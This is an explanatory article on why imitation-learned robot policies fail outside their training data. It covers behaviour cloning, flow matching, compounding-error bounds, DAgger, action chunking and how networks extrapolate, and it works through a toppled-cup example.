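# Robot control policies outside their training distribution: why their actions become unreliable and whether pre-training helps them recover

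## What does it mean for a robot policy to be outside its training distribution?

A robot policy is a function, now nearly always a neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next action. The input, or observation, usually consists of camera images, the current joint angles and an instruction in words, such as "pick up the cup". The action might be a target angle for each joint or a small movement of the gripper. Engineers build many of these policies by recording people doing a task and training the network to reproduce what they did. These policies tend to do well in situations like the recorded ones and badly in other situations, which researchers call out-of-distribution, or OOD.

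*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data and often leave the meaning implicit. This matters a lot for robot policies, because one policy may have learned from two very different datasets, and a situation can be absent from one and common in the other.

### Learning from demonstrations

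*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the usual way of collecting the recordings. A person steers the robot through the task with a set of controls while a computer logs the robot's state and the camera images. Each moment of the log becomes a training example. The network predicts the next action from the images and the state, and training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its prediction and what the person did.

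This is behaviour cloning. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, write it as

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(s^*,a^*)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\ell(\pi(s^*),a^*)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $s^*$ a state the demonstrator was in, $a^*$ the action the demonstrator took there, and $\ell$ a penalty for deviating from that action, such as the squared difference. A state is the full situation of the robot and its surroundings, though a real policy gets only the part that its sensors capture. The subscript means that the average runs only over states the demonstrator visited, so the formula puts no direct constraint on what the policy does anywhere else. The network will still return an action for any image, but how sensible that action is depends on how well the network generalises.

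Suppose engineers record 50 demonstrations of a person using a robot arm to pick up a cup, and train a policy on them. In all 50, the cup stands upright and the gripper comes down around it, closes and lifts. When the policy then runs on its own, the gripper comes down two centimetres off, and the closing fingers knock the cup onto its side. None of the demonstrations contains a cup on its side, so the loss above never included a term for that state.

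Most current policies also commit to several actions at a time by predicting an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, uses chunks of 50 actions and controls robots at up to 50 actions a second, so a chunk can cover as little as one second. A successor, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), also predicts 50 actions but executes only 15 or 25 of them, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds at the same rate, before moving to a new chunk. If the cup tips over just after the policy has computed a chunk, the fingers keep closing around where the cup was for a fraction of a second.

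### Broad data first, narrow data second

Fifty demonstrations are very little to learn from, but engineers now rarely need to train a policy from scratch. They can take a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the internet, and train it further to output robot actions. The result is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

π0 is a typical case. Black and colleagues started from a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, added a smaller network of 300 million parameters to produce the actions, and trained the combination on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Their own recordings covered 68 tasks on 7 kinds of robot, and they mixed in an open-source collection from 22 robots. That stage is pre-training, and a policy that comes out of it able to attempt many tasks is a generalist policy. In the second stage, fine-tuning (also known as post-training),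 they trained it further on a smaller and cleaner dataset for one particular job. The simplest jobs took 5 hours of data and the hardest 100 or more.

Training datasets have since grown. Xiaomi (2026) pre-trained Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 100,000 hours of manipulation data that people recorded without a robot, and the data for its second stage included over 7,200 hours from real robots in real homes. That second-stage robot data alone is not far short of π0's pre-training set, so "broad" and "narrow" are only meaningful when it is clear which model's data they describe.

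### How a flow-matching policy turns noise into an action

Demonstrators often do the same task differently. If half of them bring the gripper to the cup from the left (coded as −1) and half from the right (+1), a policy that outputs a single number and learns by squared error will output the average, 0, and drive the gripper straight into the cup. It therefore helps to have the policy represent a distribution over actions and sample one from it. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as such a distribution, $\pi(a \mid o, l)$, over actions $a$ given observations $o$ and an instruction $l$.

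Flow matching is a popular way to get such a distribution. It begins with random noise and moves it, in a few small steps, to an action. The formulas below follow Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*, with the instruction folded into the observation $o$. Write $a_1$ for a demonstrated action chunk and $a_0$ for a chunk of the same size filled with noise from a standard normal distribution. For a number $t$ between 0 and 1, blend the two:

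$$a_t = t\,a_1 + (1-t)\,a_0$$

This $t$ is flow time, which measures progress from noise to action and has nothing to do with the clock on the wall. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1 the blend moves along a straight line, and its velocity is the action minus the noise, $a_1 - a_0$. A network $v_\theta$ learns to predict that velocity from the blend, the flow time and the observation:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o,a_1,a_0,t}\left[\left\| v_\theta(a_t, t \mid o) - (a_1 - a_0)\right\|^2\right]$$

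To produce an action, the policy draws fresh noise $a_0$ and takes $1/h$ steps of size $h$, a procedure known as Euler integration:

$$a_{t+h} = a_t + h\, v_\theta(a_t, t \mid o), \qquad t = 0, h, \dots, 1-h$$

It isn't obvious that this avoids the bad average, since the loss is again a squared error. The left-or-right example is small enough to check. Many different pairs of noise and action pass through the same blend, so the best the network can do is predict their average velocity, which here works out as

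$$v(a,t) = \frac{\tanh\!\left(t a/(1-t)^2\right) - a}{1-t}$$

The tanh term is the average demonstrated approach among the pairs that could have produced the blend $a$. Early on it is close to 0, because the blend is mostly noise and gives little information about which side it came from. Later it quickly approaches −1 or +1. With ten steps of size 0.1, a noise value of 0.5 first falls toward the average, reaching about 0.35 after four steps, then rises to 1. A noise value of −0.5 ends at −1. The noise determines which side the gripper takes, and neither starting point leads to the middle.

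Black and colleagues take ten steps, Ai and colleagues take five, and *ScaleVLA* (2026) takes four. The π0 paper prints the training target as noise minus action, but its update rule needs action minus noise. *CogACT2* (2026) runs flow time in the opposite direction and has the network predict the clean action chunk directly.

The loss averages over observations in the training data, as the simpler loss did, so training never checked the velocities the network outputs for a toppled cup. The steps still produce a complete chunk, with nothing to mark the input as unusual. All the randomness comes from the initial draw of $a_0$, so the action is fixed once the noise and the observation are fixed. Some variation between draws is therefore normal even in scenes the policy handles well, and variation alone is weak evidence that the policy can't handle a scene.

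### Shifts from outside and drift from within

A robot can end up outside its training distribution because someone changed its task or setup. Gao and colleagues classify such changes for robot arms, including different lighting, a moved camera, a reworded instruction, a heavier object, a higher table and another gripper. They define each change relative to a base task, such as "put carrot on plate". A change is visual if it alters the distribution of images at the start of the task, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. A single change can belong to more than one category.

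The toppled cup doesn't fit this scheme. At the start of the attempt, the lighting, camera, cup and instruction all matched the 50 demonstrations. The policy's own error created the strange state halfway through. Spencer and colleagues call this feedback-driven covariate shift. Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur while the right answer for each input stays the same. Here it is driven by feedback because each action helps determine the next input. Their example is a self-driving car that learns from human drivers. Someone who is braking now will almost always be braking a moment later, so the car's policy learns to predict its next action from its previous one. If the car brakes by mistake, that action becomes part of the next input, and the car keeps braking.

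According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), drift leads a cloned policy to states that the expert rarely or never visited, or visited only because the demonstrations were imperfect. Slightly clumsy demonstrations can therefore contain situations that polished ones lack. Once the policy is in such a state, it has not learned how to get back to the demonstrated ones, according to *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023). Its errors can then accumulate, in the worst case growing with the square of the length of the task.

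The two kinds of shift call for different tests. An engineer can list outside changes, such as different lighting, in advance and test them one by one. Drift depends on the policy, so two policies trained on the same 50 demonstrations may drift into quite different states. The standard check in machine learning, measuring prediction error on examples held back from training, also misses drift because those examples come from the demonstrator's states too. A policy can therefore score well on them and still fail when it controls the robot. In practice the two kinds of shift often occur together. For example, a change of lighting can make the first grasp slightly worse, which then leads the policy into states the demonstrations didn't cover.

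### Unfamiliar relative to which data?

Test data are out of distribution (OOD) when they come from a distribution $P_{\text{test}}$ that differs from the training distribution $P_{\text{train}}$. Sinha and colleagues distinguish this from functional uncertainty, which concerns where a particular model's predictions can be trusted. Even when the two distributions are identical, a model may do badly on rare inputs that its finite training set barely covered.

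The toppled cup is new relative to the 50 demonstrations, which anyone could confirm by watching all 50 recordings in an afternoon. It may not be new relative to 10,000 hours of robots clearing tables and packing groceries, because a cup or a bottle has probably fallen over at some point and the operator has probably dealt with it. Confirming that would require searching the data, since watching 10,000 hours at eight hours a day would take 1,250 days. If toppled cups appear only twice, they are technically in the distribution, but the policy may still handle them badly.

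The people who build these systems also have trouble telling which tasks are outside the training distribution. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it saw in training and 60–80% of the time on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. But they could not definitively establish which tasks were unseen, because the training data may include related skills under another label or as part of another task. This makes the 60–80% range hard to read as performance on truly new situations.

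The same failure can also have different causes. In a similar case from *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a gripper closes without securing a cup, perhaps because the estimate of the cup's position was out of date, the grasp was unsuitable, or the movement was late. A miss can therefore happen in an entirely familiar scene, with the situation becoming unfamiliar only afterwards.

### Two claims about what happens next

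After the cup falls, the policy's actions may be bad without being nearly random, as they are commonly pictured. For example, the arm may smoothly close its gripper on empty air and rise to the usual height without the cup. Tang and colleagues, who trained small policies to steer a large pre-trained one, say only that the small policy's outputs "may be bad" in out-of-distribution (OOD) states, meaning states unlike the small policy's own training data.

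The other, more hopeful claim is that broad pre-training helps a policy recover. Black and colleagues expect a model trained first on broad data and then on high-quality task data to keep "a repertoire of recoveries and corrections" from the broad data, because the task data mostly lack them. Tang and colleagues suggest that their combined system "falls back" on the large pre-trained model's behavioural prior, meaning the range of actions that model is likely to produce in a scene before anything steers it towards a task.

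A policy can fall back on reasonable behaviour without recovering, that is, without reaching a state from which the robot then completes the task. In one of Tang and colleagues' simulated scenes, the arm is holding a bowl, and steering can lead the pre-trained policy to put it on the plate or on top of the cabinet. Both actions are reasonable, but the task requires the bowl to be on the plate. Similarly, with the cup on its side, a pre-trained policy might stand it up and grasp it again, or it might reach for a nearby spoon and leave the cup where it is.

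## How do small errors carry a robot into situations it has never seen?

Suppose a policy trained by behaviour cloning picks the wrong action in 1% of the states its demonstrators visited, and a task takes 100 steps. The policy would average one mistake per attempt if the robot stayed in states like those. But each mistake can move the robot into a state unlike any the demonstrators visited, where the 1% rate no longer holds.

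### Adding up the mistakes

The worst case mentioned earlier, in which errors grow with the square of the task's length, comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Write $\varepsilon$ for the policy's error rate on the demonstrators' states and $T$ for the number of steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the robot to a state that the demonstrations don't contain, and every later action is wrong as well. Step $t$ is then wrong whenever the policy has made its first mistake by step $t$. If $\varepsilon$ is the same at every step, that has probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, so the expected number of wrong steps is

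$$N = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right) = T - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\right)}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, this comes to about 37 wrong steps, against 1 if errors did not compound.

The quadratic growth is easier to see when mistakes are rarer. For small $\varepsilon$, the chance of a mistake by step $t$ is close to $t\varepsilon$, so the expected number of wrong steps in a task of $T$ steps is close to $\varepsilon T^2/2$. A policy with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ gets about 4.9 steps wrong on average in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps.

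Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general bound as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the total cost of an attempt, at most 1 per step, and $\pi^*$ is the expert who gave the demonstrations. The factor of one half has gone because $\varepsilon$ is now an average over the whole task, and the mistakes may all come early. Take a policy that always gets the first step wrong but would make no mistakes in any of the expert's later states. Its average error rate over 100 steps is still 1%, yet all 100 steps can go wrong, which is exactly $T^2\varepsilon$.

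The bound assumes that every action after the first mistake is as bad as possible. Real networks may well do better than that on unfamiliar inputs, but this has to be tested by experiment.

### How recovery changes the sum

Now let the policy sometimes get back on track. Say that after a mistake it returns to a demonstrated state with probability $r$ at each step. The chance $p_t$ of being off track at step $t$ then follows

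$$p_t = (1-r)\,p_{t-1} + \varepsilon\,(1-p_{t-1}), \qquad p_0 = 0$$

and the expected number of wrong steps is the sum of the $p_t$. Keep $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$. With $r = 0$ the sum is 37, as before. If recovery takes 50 steps on average ($r = 0.02$), it falls to 23, and if recovery takes five steps ($r = 0.2$), it falls to 4.6. With five-step recovery, a 200-step task has about 9.3 wrong steps, so the total now grows in proportion to the length.

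Ross, Gordon and Bagnell prove a more general version. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Compare handing control to the expert after $t$ steps with handing it over one step later. The only difference is one action by the policy, which is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and then costs at most $u$. Adding up all $T$ such differences gives

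$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the states that the policy itself visits. For a toppled cup $u$ is small, since a person can stand the cup up again in a few seconds. If the cup is glass and breaks, $u$ can be as large as the cost of failing the rest of the task.

A small $u$ doesn't ensure that a cloned policy will recover, because $u$ describes what the expert could do from the bad state. None of the 50 cup demonstrations shows anyone standing a cup up, so the cloned policy's error rate in the states it reaches can be high even when the expert could easily correct a mistake.

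### DAgger: labels for the policy's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is to collect training examples in the states that the policy actually reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those states.
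4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and go back to step 2.

When the gripper knocks the cup over in step 2, the expert labels the following frames with the movements that would stand the cup up again, and the next policy learns from these labels. More demonstrations with upright cups would make the first mistake rarer but add no examples of what to do afterwards. The loop has to repeat because each new policy makes somewhat different mistakes.

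With enough data per round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the resulting policies provably has a cost of at most $J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen type could reach on all the collected states. If the network can't fit the expert's corrections, $\varepsilon_N$ is large and the guarantee is weak.

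DAgger did better than earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros. In the Mario game, the expert was a planning program, which can label any number of states without human effort. A physical robot has to make the mistakes first, and then someone has to supply the corrections.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how much an expert's $n$ demonstrations can teach, and found that behaviour cloning can escape the penalty for long tasks without any DAgger-style corrections. Their result needs several conditions:

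- The total reward for an attempt lies between 0 and $R$ however long the task is, as when the robot gets 1 for success and 0 for failure.
- Training uses the logarithmic loss, $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which heavily penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability.
- One set of network parameters serves all the steps.
- The set of candidate policies, $\Pi$, includes the expert's own policy.

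For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the reward lost is then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = O\!\left(\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}\right)$$

where $J$ now stands for reward and $\log|\Pi|$ measures how many candidate policies the data must rule out. The number of steps doesn't appear. The log losses of single steps add up to the log loss of the whole demonstration, so a good fit limits the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in an attempt. If that chance is 5%, the policy loses at most 5% of $R$, whether the attempt takes 100 steps or 1,000.

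The loss grows with task length again if every step earns its own reward, because $R$ then grows with the number of steps. Training a separate policy for each step multiplies the loss by the number of steps again. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the learned policies did no worse relative to the expert as the task got longer. They still think behaviour cloning is likely to be unstable in practice, and that current theory is too coarse to explain when.

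### Continuous actions

Foster and colleagues' proof relies on the policy choosing exactly the expert's action most of the time. That is realistic when the policy chooses among a few buttons. But a robot arm's action is a list of real numbers, and if the expert moves a joint to 31.4 degrees, the policy will move it to 31.39 or 31.42. Under the error count used so far, every step is then a mistake, so $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the bounds are useless. A robot's performance depends instead on whether these tiny deviations die away or grow.

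Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that they can grow exponentially even in systems that look very forgiving. Suppose two copies of a system start in states $x_1$ and $x_1'$ and receive actions $u_k$ and $u_k'$. (The letter $u$ now means an action, as in control theory.) The authors call the system stable if, for some $C \ge 1$ and some $\rho$ between 0 and 1,

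$$\|x_{t+1}-x_{t+1}'\| \le C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x_1'\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u_k'\|$$

The effect of any nudge therefore fades. With $\rho = 0.9$, the bound on the effect falls to about a third in ten steps. The paper requires the effect to fade both when the system runs without feedback and when the expert controls it. The expert is deterministic, its actions vary smoothly with the state, and the demonstrations contain no noise. However, the learner doesn't know the system's dynamics, meaning how an action changes the state.

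The theorem concerns what the authors call simple policies. The action of a simple policy depends only on the current state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any randomness has the same distribution everywhere. There are families of stable problems in which a learner can get its error on the expert's states down to order $\varepsilon_n$ with $n$ demonstrations. Yet for any method that outputs a simple policy, at least one problem in the family has an execution error over $H$ steps of at least

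$$C_2 \min\left\{1.05^{H}\varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

$C_2$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply and how sharply the policy's average action can change. Since $1.05^{100}$ is about 130, an error too small to notice in training can matter after 100 steps. The result doesn't depend on how the learner uses the demonstrations, so it also covers reinforcement learning from recorded data. If the system is unstable without the expert, the factor is $2^H$, and no type of policy avoids it.

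These are worst cases, and the 1.05 comes from a constructed example, not from measurements on a robot. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, but its errors didn't grow with the length of the task.

### Two systems that look the same in the demonstrations

The proof rests on a pair of systems that the learner can't tell apart. Each has two state variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$ (the subscripts now number the variables), and two actions. With the authors' parameter $\mu$ set to 1/4, system A moves by

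$$x_1' = 1.25\,x_1 + 0.375\,x_2 + u_1, \qquad x_2' = -0.375\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + u_2$$

and system B by

$$x_1' = -0.9375\,x_1 + 0.375\,x_2 + u_1, \qquad x_2' = 0.5\,x_2 + u_2$$

where primes mark the values one step later. Both systems settle to zero if nobody touches them. In system A, $x_1$ would grow by itself, but a positive $x_1$ pushes $x_2$ down, and $x_2$ then pulls $x_1$ back.

In every demonstration near zero, $x_1$ is exactly 0, and the expert sets $u_1 = -0.375\,x_2$ in both systems, which cancels the influence of $x_2$ on $x_1$. A policy that copies this accurately cancels it too, but in system A that influence was keeping $x_1$ from growing. The expert compensates by adding a correction of $-1.25\,x_1$ in system A and $+0.9375\,x_1$ in system B. Both corrections are zero when $x_1 = 0$, so neither appears in these demonstrations.

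The learner has to guess, and because a smooth policy is roughly linear near zero, its guess there amounts to adding $a\,x_1$ for some number $a$. Each step then multiplies $x_1$ by $1.25 + a$ in system A and by $-0.9375 + a$ in system B. These factors always differ by 2.1875, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1, a range only 2 wide. Whatever $a$ is, a small push away from 0 makes $x_1$ grow by at least 9% a step in one of the systems. In the paper's construction, the push comes from attempts that start in another region, where the expert's action is a complicated function that the learner can only approximate.

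So the demonstrations don't show the learner which way to push back, and more of the same kind won't either. The authors point out that a learner given the system's dynamics could avoid the problem. Recordings of the same arm doing other things might contain some information about those dynamics. The theorem covers learners that have only the expert's demonstrations, so it leaves open whether broad pre-training helps.

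### Ways around the lower bound

Simchowitz and colleagues use a one-variable system to show how more complicated policies can avoid compounding errors: $x' = \pm\rho x + u$, where $\rho$ is a known number above 1 and the sign is unknown. A policy with memory can infer the sign from the previous step and cancel the deviation exactly. A policy without memory can alternate between $u = -\rho x$ and $u = \rho x$, since one of the two must bring $x$ to zero, where it stays.

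Flipping a coin between those two actions also works most of the time. Each flip has an even chance of bringing $x$ to zero, so after ten steps only 1 attempt in 1,024 is still off target, though the deviation in that attempt has become very large. A simple policy can't represent this kind of randomness, which depends on the state, but diffusion policies, close relatives of flow-matching policies, can. Still, the paper proves that a broad class of random policies with smooth averages does worse in execution than its training error suggests.

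The other solution is to collect demonstrations in which the expert's states spread out in all directions around the usual path. Plain behaviour cloning is then enough, and the error bound grows only in proportion to the length of the task. In the two-system example, a few demonstrations with $x_1$ slightly away from 0 would let the policy learn the right correction.

### Why doing nothing beat every learned policy

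The authors also simulated a four-dimensional version of system A. They trained small networks on 8,192 demonstrations and ran them for up to 32 steps from 80 starting states. The expert keeps $x_1$ at zero, so they measured failure by how far $x_1$ strayed.

Plain behaviour cloning with a squared-error loss did badly, and its execution error rose during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. A diffusion policy did better, and improved further when it executed actions in chunks of 4 or 8. But taking random actions, or none at all, led to larger deviations from the expert at first and smaller ones by the end than any learned policy.

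A one-variable example shows how this can happen. Let $x' = 0.9x + u$, where the right action is always $u = 0$, and compare three ways of getting it wrong:

- **Random noise.** If $u$ is fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the system shrinks each kick while new ones arrive from both sides. The typical size of $x$ levels off at about 0.23.
- **A constant push.** If $u$ is always 0.1, the pushes add up in one direction, and $x$ levels off at 1.
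- **An error that depends on the state.** If $u = 0.2x$, the system becomes $x' = 1.1x$. Starting from $x = 0.001$, the first action is off by only 0.0002. But $x$ passes 0.23 after 58 steps and reaches nearly 14 after 100.

The noisy policy has by far the larger error near $x = 0$, where the demonstrations are, so an ordinary test would rank it last. But its errors don't depend on the state, and the system keeps damping them out. The state-dependent error grows as $x$ moves away from 0, and it always pushes $x$ further away.

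The simulated system returns to the goal by itself, and the score rewards staying there. A robot arm can't pick up a cup by doing nothing, so the result isn't a reason to use random actions in real tasks.

### Longer chunks and noisier demonstrations

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that executing actions in chunks can stop the exponential growth of errors when the system is stable without feedback. During a chunk the policy can't react to its own deviations, so the system has time to shrink them. Chunks need only be moderately long for the total error to stay within a constant factor of the error on the expert's states, however long the task.

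Suppose the policy in the example above still uses $u = 0.2x$, but plans as though the system were $x' = 0.5x + u$, in which that action would shrink $x$. It plans a chunk of $\ell$ actions from the current $x$ and executes them all without observing the state again. In the real system, each chunk multiplies $x$ by $2(0.9)^\ell - 0.7^\ell$. With $\ell = 1$ the factor is 1.1, and the deviation grows as before. With $\ell = 6$ it is 0.95, and with $\ell = 10$ it is 0.67, so the same flawed policy now brings $x$ back toward zero.

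The factor depends on how many predicted actions the robot executes, so predicting ten actions and executing one leaves it at 1.1. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the number of actions predicted made less difference. On a simulated running robot that isn't stable without feedback, chunking made the results much worse.

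The paper argues that robot arms usually satisfy the stability condition, because the policy sends target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. This seems right for the arm but is less clear for the objects around it, since a toppled cup doesn't stand up again when the arm reaches its target.

For systems without this stability, they change the demonstrations instead. While the expert performs the task, they add random noise to the actions the robot executes but record the actions the expert intended. The noise knocks the robot slightly off course, and the recordings show how the expert gets back. The noise pushes the robot furthest in the directions where disturbances grow fastest, which is also where the policy most needs examples. Mixing these recordings with clean ones keeps the total error within a factor proportional to the task's length, provided the dynamics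 are smooth and the expert can stabilise the system.

On the running robot, this did about as well as DAgger, although all the data was collected before any policy was trained. Performance collapsed when the noisy actions were recorded instead of the clean ones.

### Is compounding error really why chunks help?

Action chunking is commonly thought to help because the policy makes fewer decisions, and so has fewer chances to go wrong. Two studies from 2026 tested this explanation on robot manipulation and found that it accounts for at most part of the benefit. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunking with a delayed policy, which picks a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes just as many decisions as an ordinary one,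 so by this explanation it shouldn't help.

It helped a lot on the Libero simulation tasks and less on a harder tool-hanging task. The table gives each method's success rate, in percent, at its best setting. "Random delay" means the policy picks a new random delay for each action.

| Lazzati and colleagues' tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
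| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

They argue that an older observation is closer to the demonstrations because fewer errors had built up when it was recorded. In a worst-case model with smooth dynamics, they show that the error of an ordinary policy can grow like $2^H$, while both chunks and delays of $k$ steps limit the growth to $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For $H = 20$ and $k = 10$, that is 121 instead of about a million. When the action is the arm's next position, the growth is much slower, of order $H^2$ without chunks and $H^2/k$ with them.

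On Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovered only about half of the benefit of chunking. The paper attributes the rest to averaging. A chunking policy learns to predict each action from many earlier observations, and mixing those predictions cancels some of their individual errors. The good results with random delays are consistent with this explanation.

Lazzati and colleagues also found a benefit of chunks that is largely unrelated to compounding error. People often act on information that isn't in the current image. Researchers call such demonstrators non-Markovian because their actions depend on the past as well as the present state. In demonstrations of opening a drawer, for example, people paused for several steps when they reached the handle. The images during the pause all look alike, so a policy that receives only the latest one can't determine how long the pause has lasted, but a chunk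 can contain the whole pause.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared the two explanations in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. They trained diffusion policies on four simulated tasks, including attaching a table leg and inserting a gear. Each policy predicted 15 actions from the last two images, and they varied how many of those actions it executed before it used new images. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best on every task. With demonstrations from an automated expert that used only the current situation, executing one action at a time was best or nearly best. When they added pauses and repeated alignment movements to the scripted expert for the table-leg task, executing more actions at a time became useful again.

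They then tried to reduce compounding error directly on the table-leg task. If compounding error were the main reason for executing longer chunks, reducing it should have made short chunks work best. With only 100 demonstrations from the scripted expert, executing four actions at a time worked best. That expert had no pauses or habits to copy, which suggests that compounding error mattered there. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 shifted the best length only slightly.

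Three rounds of a DAgger variant also had little effect on the best length. Each round added 40 corrections from the point where an attempt started to go wrong. The corrections fixed missed insertions, but policies trained on the pausing expert still repeatedly lined up with the table leg without ever grasping it.

This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' tool-hanging result, where longer chunks helped even though the expert used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Zhang and colleagues' small dataset of 100 demonstrations may explain the difference. The expert's success rate of only about 70% could also explain it. If dataset size is the reason, compounding error should matter most for policies like the one trained on 50 cup demonstrations, and less for those trained on hundreds.

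Giving the policy a longer history of images removed most of the need to execute actions in long chunks. On a real two-armed robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, a policy with two images of history succeeded in 50% of 20 trials when it executed two actions at a time and in 75% when it executed eight. With eight images of history, it succeeded in 90% with two actions and 60% with eight. Twenty trials per setting leave wide margins of error, but a task of sliding paper into a small bag showed the same reversal. A policy that gets a new image after every two actions can also respond sooner to unexpected events, such as a second pill starting to slide out.

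## What does a policy do on unfamiliar inputs: act at random, average or replay?

In experiments so far, robot policies given inputs unlike their training data have more often averaged or replayed training actions than acted at random. This differs from the common view that their actions become nearly random. Worst-case bounds on compounding error are more pessimistic still, because they count every action outside the training data as wrong.

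### What the loss leaves open

The training loss covers only the demonstrations, as *VLS* (2026), a paper on steering pre-trained policies, notes. Policies that act the same way on the demonstrated observations therefore have the same loss, even if they act differently elsewhere, so there is good reason to expect unreliable actions on unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose that only the cup's position $x$ along the table varies, that the demonstrations have the cup at 0, 10, 20 centimetres and so on, and that the right action is to send the gripper to $x$. Then the policies

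$$\pi_1(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi_2(x) = x + 5\sin(\pi x/10)$$

both fit the demonstrations perfectly. With the cup at 5 centimetres, $\pi_1$ sends the gripper to 5 and $\pi_2$ sends it to 10. The loss can't choose between them, so the choice depends on the network's architecture and on how gradient descent arrives at its weights. These may still lead to regular behaviour in the gaps between demonstrations.

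### Drifting towards an average

The prevailing belief in machine learning was that networks behave erratically on such inputs, and that they do so with high confidence. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found something more orderly. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move towards one constant value. That value was close to the best guess a network could make if it had to ignore the input, which the paper calls the optimal constant solution:

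$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the training labels and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. With a squared-error loss, $f^*$ is the average label. For an ordinary classifier, it is the frequency of each class, so with ten equally common classes the network drifts towards giving each one a probability of 10%.

The evidence came from eight datasets, including photographs of objects, skin lesions, faces and product reviews. Kang and colleagues tested each network on shifted data, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs. To measure the size of the shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets of data apart. A score of 0.5 means it could not, and a score of 1 means it always could. The higher the score, the closer the predictions came to the constant. (The score is imperfect, since data can be easy to tell apart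 without being any harder to predict.)

Their explanation starts with a single layer, which multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix and adds a fixed bias. After training, the matrix responds strongly to only a few directions, mostly those of the training examples' features. The features of an unfamiliar image point partly in other directions, so less of the signal gets through, and the same happens in later layers. If five successive layers each passed on 60% of the usual signal, only about 8% would remain.

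The biases are the same for every input, so they dominate the output as the signal fades. Kang and colleagues calculated what their networks return when the signal entering a late layer is zero, and the result closely matched the best constant guess. Their theory partly explains the match. In a simplified classifier with labels of −1 and +1, the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. If those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, the bias will be close to the constant guess.

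Images altered to fool a digit classifier were an exception. They produced larger features than normal images, and the predictions moved away from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces had the same effect on a network that estimates age, although blurring the faces did not. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. So a network can also respond strongly and wrongly to something in an unfamiliar input.

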